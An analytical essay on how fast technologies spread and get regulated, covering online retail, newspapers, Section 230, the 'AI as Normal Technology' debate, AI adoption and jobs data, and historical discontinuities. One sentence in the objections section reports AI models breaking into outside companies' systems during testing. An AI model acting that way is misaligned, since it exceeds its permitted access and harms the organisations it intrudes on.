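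The pandemic briefly broke the trend. From early 2015 to early 2020, the online share rose by one percentage point a year, from 6.9% to 11.9%. It then jumped to 16.3% in one quarter, about four years' growth at the earlier rate. When shops reopened, many customers returned to them. By the second quarter of 2022 the share was 14.2%, almost exactly the level that growth of one point a year would have produced.

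Newspaper advertising did the reverse, holding up for a decade and then collapsing. Revenue was higher in 2005 than in 1995, when Stoll assured readers that no online database would replace their daily paper. It fell by 44% in the next four years and by 81% over fifteen, or about 85% after inflation. The recession of 2008 and 2009 made the fall steeper, but revenue did not recover when the economy did. Readers' payments hardly changed in cash terms, from $10.7 billion in 2005 to $11.6 billion in 2022. (The figures since 2013 are estimates based on the few newspaper companies whose shares trade publicly.)

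Retail moved online more slowly than advertising partly because more had to change. To sell groceries or furniture online, a company needs warehouses, vans and a way to handle returns, and shoppers decide separately about each sort of purchase. Total retail sales also include cars and petrol, which people still mostly buy in person. An advertiser can move its budget to a website when its current contract ends, with no goods to deliver. Odlyzko expected slow adoption because millions of people must each make up their minds, which described shoppers well but advertisers poorly.

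Newspapers also depended on classified advertisements for jobs, cars and homes, which brought in about 40% of their advertising revenue in 2000 and were unusually easy to replace. Websites such as Craigslist ran most of these ads for free, with no length limit, and let people search them. Landlords advertise where most tenants are looking, which attracts more tenants, so once enough people had switched, the rest had good reason to follow. By 2012, classified revenue had fallen by roughly three-quarters.

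Newspapers had the readers to earn the money back online, but advertisers now had almost unlimited other places to buy space. LION Publishers' *Newspapers miss out on huge growth in digital ad revenue* reports that newspapers' digital advertising revenue grew only from $3.2 billion in 2007 to $3.5 billion in 2014. According to Media Confidential (2022), a blog citing federal surveys, advertising on web platforms rose from $49.3 billion in 2013 to $160 billion in 2020. Newsroom jobs fell from about 74,000 in 2006 to just over 30,000 in 2020.

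In 2005, ten years into the commercial Web, newspaper publishers had record advertising revenue, but weekday circulation had fallen from 62 million in 1990 to 53 million, and most adults were already online. Adoption of the internet was gradual, but this case is still a problem for the slow-adoption premise. Newspapers had ten years to adjust, but they had little reason to do so while advertising revenue, the figure their owners cared about most, was strong. The change then reached journalists, as it had telephone operators, much faster than the national averages would have suggested.

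### The decision to regulate later

US policymakers made their main choices before any of this was visible. In February 1996 Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating a website or internet provider as the publisher of what its users post. Someone libelled in a user's comment generally cannot sue the site that hosts it, though they could sue a newspaper for printing a libellous letter. The law also protects sites that choose to remove material. It has exceptions, notably for federal crimes and copyright.

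In its July 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, the White House asked governments to let the private sector lead, prefer industry self-regulation and avoid new taxes on internet commerce. President Clinton directed federal agencies to follow these principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). Ira Magaziner, the adviser in charge, described the Framework as a commitment by government not to act, according to the law firm newsletter *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997).

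The administration argued that internet technology was changing so quickly that rules were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". For electronic payments, for example, it recommended monitoring experiments case by case, while accepting that government might eventually have to protect consumers and keep the systems sound. It also correctly expected internet commerce to reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century. Online retail alone came to about $28 billion in 2000.

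The policy of waiting therefore relied heavily on the response premise, that the government would act once it understood the problems. The technology scholar David Collingridge had described the risk in 1980. By the time the government understood the problems, the technology would be much harder to change.

How long governments took to act depends on the starting point chosen. The table measures from the first prominent report, official action or public campaign on each problem to the date the main provisions of a law took effect.

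| Problem | Clock starts | Law | Main provisions in force | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online copying of films and music (US) | 1995, government report | Digital Millennium Copyright Act, 1998 | 1998–2000 | 3–5 years |
| Websites collecting children's data (US) | 1996, campaign group's report | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, 1998 | 2000 | 4 years |
| Websites collecting adults' data (US) | 1998, Federal Trade Commission survey | California Consumer Privacy Act, 2018 | 2020 | 22 years |
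| Sex trafficking through online advertisements (US) | 2010, Craigslist closes its adult section under pressure from state officials | FOSTA, an amendment to Section 230, 2018 | 2018 | 8 years |
| Illegal hate speech on platforms (EU) | 2016, voluntary code for platforms | Digital Services Act, 2022 | 2024 | 8 years |
| Harmful material shown to children (UK) | 2019, government white paper | Online Safety Act, 2023 | 2025 | 6 years |

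Several of these lags would be longer if measured from an earlier starting point. Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in 2006. The British duties to protect children and Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s both took effect in 2025, 19 years later.

The longest lag in the table is for adults' privacy in the United States. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, found that most commercial websites collected personal information but only 14% gave any notice of what they did with it. In 2000 it asked Congress for a privacy law. Congress repeatedly considered general privacy bills, including in 2022 and 2024, but passed none, and California eventually passed its own law. The European Union had adopted general data protection rules in 1995, before most Europeans had used the web, and replaced them with the stricter General Data Protection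 Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018.

Problems with the liability shield also appeared early. In April 1995 someone posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts mocking the victims of the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave Kenneth Zeran's name and phone number. Zeran had nothing to do with the advertisements but received many threatening calls. He complained to the company, but more advertisements appeared. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected America Online even though he had notified it. Congress did not substantially narrow the shield until 2018, when it passed FOSTA.

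Lack of time does not explain these delays. Congress passed the copyright law less than two years after countries agreed the treaties behind it, and the children's privacy law within three years of the first prominent report on the problem. Film studios and record companies wanted the copyright law, and few politicians wanted to oppose protecting children. Rules on adults' data, however, would have threatened a growing industry's business model, and the people they would have protected were not well organised.

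Defenders of the 1990s policy reply that early rules would have blocked much of what people now value. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it screened them for offensive language. A company could have reduced its legal risk by not moderating at all. Section 230 removed that incentive and allowed sites to carry reviews, videos and encyclopaedia entries by strangers without checking each one first. Defenders can also cite Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022), who estimated that the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the rate at which new ones appeared.

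The reply is more convincing against strict early rules than against modest ones. Under the 1998 copyright law, a site that hosts users' uploads can lose its protection if it ignores a valid request to take down an infringing copy. YouTube started in 2005 and became the world's largest video site under that rule. A similar rule for defamation might have given Zeran a remedy, but it would also have let people pressure sites into deleting true but damaging statements about them.

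## The claim that AI will spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the most influential case that AI will spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they predict that AI will transform the economy and society, but over decades. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet.

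Their argument relies on the slow-adoption premise and hardly at all on the continuity premise. They accept that AI methods could improve suddenly, but argue that most people feel no effect until a company has built a product around the new method and customers have changed how they work to use it. They therefore consider the argument "applicable even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up".

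### Four stages and what slows each one

The table follows Narayanan's slides for a talk of the same name at a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Building products | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | Unreliability; fitting the product to real tasks |
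| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it; safety |
| Adaptation | Products tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms; changing laws and norms |

AI products take time to develop because developers have to learn from real use, where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself, since losing a practice game harms no one. Developers of driverless cars also improved their software through repeated rounds of driving and collecting data. But each round could be only somewhat larger than the last, because a mistake could kill someone, and the process took more than two decades. Much workplace knowledge is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat this learning in every industry, or even in every company.

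Fitting a system to one workplace can also cost more than it saves. Svanberg and colleagues (2024), whose work Brookings summarises in *The last mile problem in AI*, imagined a bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, too little to pay for a custom computer vision system. They estimated that, across the US economy, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the wages firms paid for work that computer vision could do. General models weaken this argument, because a baker may now be able to photograph the ingredients and ask a chatbot.

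Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors do the most harm. Epic, a medical records software company, sold hospitals a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospital use it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its signals was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually meant the doctor already suspected an infection. Such errors are hard to spot in a complicated model, which helps explain why organisations that make high-stakes predictions about people still mostly use simple statistical methods.

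They also think benchmarks have misled people about everything after the first stage. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but answering exam questions is not what lawyers do at work. An AI's sorting of legal requests by area of law is easy to grade because each request has a right answer. Grading a court filing it drafts is much harder, since good lawyers disagree about strategy, yet automating that work would change the profession far more.

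### Why rewiring a factory took decades

The essay's historical model is *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), in which the economic historian Paul David tried to explain why the widespread use of computers had raised business productivity so little. David found the same puzzle in electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Their share reached half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged only in the following decade.

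In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Owners put the machines that needed the most power nearest the shaft and built factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short. The whole system had to turn even if only one machine was in use.

The first factories to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order that work passed between them. Workers could also stop one machine without stopping the rest.

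Few owners did this quickly, because their old buildings and engines still worked, and scrapping them made sense only when they wore out or the firm expanded. Electricity was also expensive until utilities built large power stations. Engineers and architects had to learn to design the new factories, and managers had to reorganise the work inside them. David estimated that the spread of electric motors accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

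Some of these causes apply to AI better than others. A law firm can start using a chatbot without rebuilding its office, but it may gain little until it changes who drafts documents, who checks them and how it bills clients.

### How far AI has spread

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor complained that people confuse access to AI with use of it, and argued that what matters is how long people use it and for what. The latest figures do vary widely depending on the measure.

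| Measure | Figure in 2026 |
|---|---|
| People who use AI | More than 1 billion |
| US employees who use it at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| US employees who use it at work daily | 16% |
| US businesses that use it | 25% |
| Companies reporting any effect on operating profit | 37% |

The business figure comes from the Census Bureau, as reported in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The employee figures come from Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, published in November, and the profit figure comes from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August. The share of companies profiting from AI seems higher than the share using it only because the surveys cover different companies. The Census Bureau includes very small firms, while McKinsey's respondents come disproportionately from large ones. McKinsey's figure was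 flat from its previous survey, even though AI models had improved greatly in between.

Business adoption has still been faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. The Census Bureau's first estimate was that 3.7% of firms used AI in September 2023. A later Census working paper, summarised in The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, put the share at 18% in late 2025 and early 2026. Those firms employed 32% of workers, because large firms were more likely to use AI. Electric motors took about ten years to go from under 5% of factory power to 25%, while the share of firms using AI rose by a similar amount in three.

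However, the comparison overstates AI adoption. The Census Bureau broadened its question in between, and a firm can count as a user when a few employees consult a chatbot, while the motors were driving machines. Businesses also don't expect a sudden rush. *高盛AI报告* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, reports that 28.2% expected to use AI within six months. The Census Bureau also asks current users this question, so the figure implies a rise of about three percentage points.

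Hours of use are harder to measure. A survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. If AI saves a quarter of the time people spend using it, it would raise output per hour by 0.1% to 0.9%. Narayanan and Kapoor relied on this estimate, which is now two years old.

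Some of their other evidence has held up poorly. They pointed out in the guide that ChatGPT had grown only from 100 million to 200 million users in the year after its initial rush. By the time the guide appeared in September 2025, OpenAI was reporting about 700 million weekly users.

Software has changed much faster than other work. More than 60% of firms in computing and publishing use AI, and about half of professional developers told the programming site Stack Overflow in 2025 that they used AI tools daily. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest. A year later, according to the critical response *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), some companies wrote very little code by hand, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had written about 90% of its own code.

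In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) replies that coding was only about a third of a software engineer's work. Engineers also have to find out what customers need, and to test, maintain and take responsibility for what they release. If AI makes coding ten times faster and changes nothing else, the whole job still takes 70% as long as before, and even instant coding would only reduce that to about two-thirds.

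Narayanan also thinks unreliability is holding back adoption. An AI agent with 70% accuracy might complete the same 70% of tasks every time, so a firm could safely hand those over. Or it might fail unpredictably on 30% of attempts at any task, so somebody would have to check all its work. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

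Narayanan still expects the economic changes to take a couple of decades, "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself, which he doubts would put people out of work suddenly. By November 2026, he and his colleagues were putting more emphasis on what institutions must do in that time. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they announced a research organisation to study the bottlenecks and wrote that adapting to advanced AI "will require dramatic institutional change". For example, they want researchers to ask how to speed up clinical trials if these delay new drugs. The paper comes much closer than the 2025 essay to admitting that the response premise needs work.

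A forecast of change "over decades" is too vague to judge after 20 months. Narayanan and Kapoor came closer to a dated forecast in the guide, where they said that 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025". At the end of 2026, that is holding up for most workplaces but is already wrong for programmers.

### Jobs since 2023

The first strong evidence that AI was reducing employment concerned young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, used monthly records for millions of US workers from the payroll company ADP. It ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do, and compared workers of different ages. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, after allowing for how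 each firm was doing overall. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. These changes probably don't explain the whole pattern, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found it when they left out technology firms. The gap has also grown. An August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab put young workers' employment in highly exposed occupations about 19% below its expected level, according to *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026).

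Broader studies have found much smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records. They found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average changes larger than 1%, though their data ended in 2024. In the Census working paper, two-thirds of firms using AI said it mainly helped workers with their tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs because of it. These results are compatible with the Stanford ones, because a fall in hiring of young people in a few occupations barely changes the average for all workers.

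Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals a month overall. The count may be too high, because companies would rather blame AI than admit that business is bad. Narayanan says that in every case his team examined, the company was under financial pressure. The count could instead be too low, because it leaves out jobs that companies never advertised. Goldman also estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs above the normal trend. Those jobs are temporary, however, and few laid-off marketing staff can retrain as electricians in time to get one.

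Goldman's analysts wrote in August 2026 that AI's effects on employment were "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). By late October they saw these effects spreading to finance, telecoms and administrative services. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that people who lose AI-exposed jobs take about five weeks longer to find new work, and that workers aged 35 and over suffer most. Young people are also having trouble getting into these occupations.

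Goldman expected no large wave of layoffs until later (*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Lichtenberg, 2026). Its economist Joseph Briggs forecasts that AI could displace one in 11 workers, but finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (*AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, Lichtenberg, 2026). The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu had earlier found that almost all US losses of routine jobs since the mid-1980s came in or around recessions. Firms could therefore adopt AI gradually for years and then cut many jobs within months, and workers would have had little warning from the low layoff figures of 2026.

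Forecasts of rapid job losses have done badly too. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016, according to Prospect magazine.

Narayanan also cites bank tellers and translators as jobs that survived automation, but these examples are less convincing. The number of American tellers grew for decades after cash machines arrived, then fell roughly 40% from its peak as customers moved to online banking. Narayanan said in 2026 that translator employment had been more or less stable, but the 2025 essay listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses.

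### Three objections

Critics object that electricity is a poor comparison for AI because AI users need no new wires or motors. *AI is Not Normal Technology* compares AI with search engines, social media and smartphones, which took years to spread. The share of American adults using social media rose from 5% in 2005 to over 40% in 2010, according to the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank. EIG finds that AI adoption is very fast compared with that of physical technologies but less remarkable compared with that of digital ones.

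Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably made adoption slightly faster. They think it mostly makes adoption feel faster, because people have to decide about each new use as soon as they hear of it. In the 1990s, many people didn't face that decision because they couldn't afford a computer. The objection is strong for individuals, given the billion users, but weaker for companies, where the unchanged profit figure suggests that access was never the main obstacle.

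AI can also help with its own adoption. People had to redesign factories to use electric motors, whereas an AI agent can itself connect a company's old databases, write the training manual and answer employees' questions. AI may also substitute for scarce managers. A Roots of Progress article on Indian factories argues that small family firms rely on relatives because owners struggle to find supervisors they trust, and that AI could do some of the supervision.

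One of the guide's examples supports this objection. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models, which reason through a problem before answering, less than 1% of users tried them on any given day. Users had to choose them from a menu. In August 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT choose automatically, and within days the share among non-paying users had risen to 7%, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Better design removed an obstacle that had looked like slow human learning. But better design cannot remove a licensing law or settle who is liable for a wrong diagnosis, and more capable AI can create more work. Narayanan notes that AI has made lawsuits easier to file, which gives lawyers and courts more to deal with.

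The most serious objection to the gradualist argument is that some harms require no adoption. The guide says that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", but in 2026 models from several developers broke into outside companies' systems during testing. Other harms require only a few users. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) notes that AI found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software in 2026. A criminal group with a model that finds such vulnerabilities can attack hospitals that have never bought any AI.

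Narayanan and Kapoor reply that society can stop many attacks with defences outside the AI model. An AI writing a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so they would rather strengthen email filters than try to make the model refuse. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. But organisations have to adopt these defences, and slow adoption helps attackers. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts, many of which had not installed the fix.

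## How often past technologies jumped ahead of their trend

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption could hold even if AI methods improved suddenly, but most versions of the gradualist argument also depend on technology improving without large jumps. The main evidence on how often such jumps happen comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. Between 2015 and 2020 its researchers looked for them in the records of ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports what they found in 37 trends.

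### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers started from a technology that someone suspected had jumped ahead of its trend, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793. They looked for a measure with usable historical data, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. For each new record on that measure, they decided whether earlier progress looked more like a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculated the average yearly rate of that progress.

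The size of a discontinuity, in years, is the jump divided by the earlier yearly rate of progress, minus the years since the last record. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and reaches 800 with a new machine. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and five years have passed, so the machine is 95 years ahead of its trend. Because of the subtraction, a technology that stands still for a century and then catches up with its trend all at once does not count as a discontinuity.

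For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses doublings. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. This figure rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, or one doubling every 500 years. In 1945 the atomic bomb "Fat Man" reached about 4,500, which is about 11.1 doublings above 2, so on these round numbers it came some 5,600 years early.

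With more exact data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the figure at around 7,000 years. It also fits a straight line, and an exponential that leaves out early gunpowder, and both give more than 3,000 years. The precise number means little, but the bomb was far ahead of the earlier trend on any sensible reading of it.

Other trends were much less clear. The data on book production, for example, had only one or two points per century, so a point 100 years ahead of the best-guess curve was not very surprising. A researcher therefore judged subjectively whether each jump clearly broke with the earlier trend, and the group called those that did "robust". Grace expected many small errors in the data but would have been surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the largest events.

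### Ten large jumps

Ten events clearly put some measure of technological progress more than a century ahead of its trend. Most of the jump sizes below come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020).

| Year | Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
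| 1858 | SS Great Eastern | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
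| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Another five events, including the Eiffel Tower and the warship HMS Warrior, were clearly 10 to 100 years ahead of trend. Forty-eight more were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess curve, but the earlier trends were too noisy or short for the researchers to be confident.

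Large, clear jumps appeared in 12 of the 38 trends (32%) in the project's final tables. They occurred at a rate of about 0.001 per trend per year, so someone who followed a trend for 30 years would have about a 3% chance of seeing one. But the jumps were so big that they supplied 14% of all progress in the average trend.

The 32% is an upper bound because AI Impacts looked specifically for technologies that might have jumped. It gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. A sample chosen this way will overestimate how often technologies jump in general. The bound is rough, since AI Impacts studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period.

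In *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), the independent researcher Nuño Sempere used a less biased sample of 50 technologies, taken from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He judged that 12 of them (24%) had made a large jump. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 4 (8%). These are one person's judgements, mostly from reading encyclopaedia entries. Even so, a range of 8% to 24% suggests that large jumps are unusual but not extremely rare.

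### Why progress jumped

Several of the jumps happened because a technology's progress on one measure didn't count until it reached a threshold on another. Ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner of 1909, so it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend if it had been able to cross the ocean. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the shortest crossing is about 1,600 miles.

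Aircraft got faster from 1903 to 1919 without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a converted bomber in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so the record reflected 16 years of progress in aircraft speed all at once.

A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees travels v²/g, where v is its launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 1,600 miles, it has to start at about 5 kilometres a second, which carries it over the ocean at about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, a 1945 Lockheed Constellation, flew at 288 knots.

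The first intercontinental missile was bound to break the speed record by an enormous margin, because a slower one would have fallen short. The Soviet R-7, which first flew successfully in August 1957, probably travelled at around 10,000 knots. It was at least a century ahead of the trend even if this estimate is far off, since a missile less than a century ahead would have travelled at under 2,314 knots and come down within 300 kilometres.

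An observer in the early 1950s could have predicted roughly when this jump would happen by extending the trend in rocket speeds to the speed needed for an ocean crossing. Rockets were improving faster than aircraft, but no one could have seen the jump coming from the trend in Atlantic crossing times. Similarly, the metal pellets that American scientists shot into space in 1957 were 35 years ahead of the altitude trend after one day of travel, but would have looked less surprising on a graph of liquid-fuelled rockets alone.

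Nuclear weapons arrived with much less warning. Physicists discovered fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei, only at the end of 1938, and few of them thought a bomb was possible until shortly before one existed. The United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project to build it. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* points out that the government started almost as soon as it realised a bomb was feasible. The bomb was apparently worth building before anyone knew how to build it, so small, cheap versions did not come first.

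AI Impacts thinks the main cause of the jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons was the huge gap between the energy in atomic nuclei and the energy in chemical bonds. No one could have inferred that gap from trends in chemical explosives. People often attribute the jump instead to the critical mass, the minimum amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, also depended on new science. Physicists thought the standard theory, from 1957, ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that temperature, and in 1987 a related one worked at over 90 kelvin. The theory was a worse guide here than no theory, because it gave experts a reason to expect progress to stop.

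Some jumps happened mainly because somebody wanted an extreme result. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. Its shells rose about 25 miles, while the previous known altitude record was about one mile. The gun was inaccurate and wore out its barrels quickly. Engineers could perhaps have built one years earlier if anyone had thought it worthwhile.

Jumps were more common in single features of a product than in measures closer to its value. The 16 trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern. In 2014 dollars, an extra bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, and TNT had cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough, because the bomb's price covers the whole weapon and the TNT price covers only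 the explosive, but it shows no sign of a sudden saving. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they have searched hard for small improvements. This is only weakly reassuring, because a bomb that one aircraft could carry changed warfare whatever it cost per ton.

People also need to be following a trend to get any warning from it. One commenter on Sempere's article asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the point of view of Tokugawa Japan, which had shut out most foreign trade for two centuries when American steam warships arrived in 1853. Western shipbuilders had been improving steamships for decades, but most Japanese had never seen one.

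### Jumps and lasting changes of rate

Progress often stayed faster after a jump. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in the rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is coming. The table combines AI Impacts' figures with two figures, for light and telecommunications, from Korzekwa's *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022).

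| Measure | Turning point | Rate before | Rate after | Clear jump at that point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmest superconductor | YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | Yes, 140 years |
| Aircraft speed record | Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | Yes, 19 years |
| Land speed record | Jet-propelled cars, 1960s | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | No |
| Brightest artificial light | Laser, 1960 | Doubled in about 10 years | Doubled in 6 months | No |
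| Telecommunications (capacity times distance) | Fibre optics | Doubled in 6 years | Doubled in 2 years | No |

The last three rows matter as much as the first two. Someone who checked only for jumps would have called progress in telecommunications smooth, even though its speed tripled. A lasting increase in the rate of progress leaves institutions less time to prepare for every later advance, whereas a jump cuts their preparation time only once.

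But acceleration does not always follow. The Egyptians went from building the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser to building one of 146.5 metres in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. Korzekwa also cites computer hardware as a counterexample, which improved at a remarkably steady rate while engineers replaced one underlying technology with another.

Korzekwa notes that the first version of a new technology is usually terrible, which can give people time to adjust. The transatlantic telegraph and transatlantic flight were both adopted slowly after a jump in capability. The telegraph cable of 1858 took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed within weeks, and the next working one came eight years later. Alcock and Brown's flight across the Atlantic ended in a crash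 landing in an Irish bog, and regular passenger flights began only two decades later.

The atomic bomb is the clearest exception to gradual progress. Because materials were scarce and the country was at war, the Manhattan Project's engineers solved the practical problems before the first test explosion. Three weeks after that test, the United States destroyed Hiroshima.

### Technologies that improved smoothly

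Many famous inventions produced no clear jump. Penicillin did not put the decline in American syphilis deaths more than ten years ahead of its trend, partly because doctors already had a fairly effective, though unpleasant, drug. Particle accelerators and the total capacity of transatlantic cables also improved smoothly.

Computer chess also improved smoothly, even though IBM's Deep Blue made headlines by beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracked the rating of the best program each year from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, put the rating four years ahead of trend, and part of it came from faster computers that the testers introduced at about the same time. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, programs could play at the level of weak human players by 1957, but the best program's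 rating didn't pass the best human's until 2006, which gave anyone following the ratings nearly half a century of warning.

AlexNet, an image-recognition program often credited with starting the modern boom in neural networks, is harder to classify. It mislabelled 16.4% of the pictures in the annual ImageNet contest in 2012. The best programs had mislabelled 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, a fall of 2.4 percentage points in a year. AlexNet cut the error rate by another 9.4 points. At the earlier pace that would have taken nearly four years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of a straight-line trend.

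AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also measures the jump against two other curves, which are more plausible because cutting the error rate by one percentage point gets harder as errors become rare. Using the logarithm of the error rate gives a jump of four years, and using one divided by the error rate gives six. All three estimates rest on a trend drawn from only two earlier contests.

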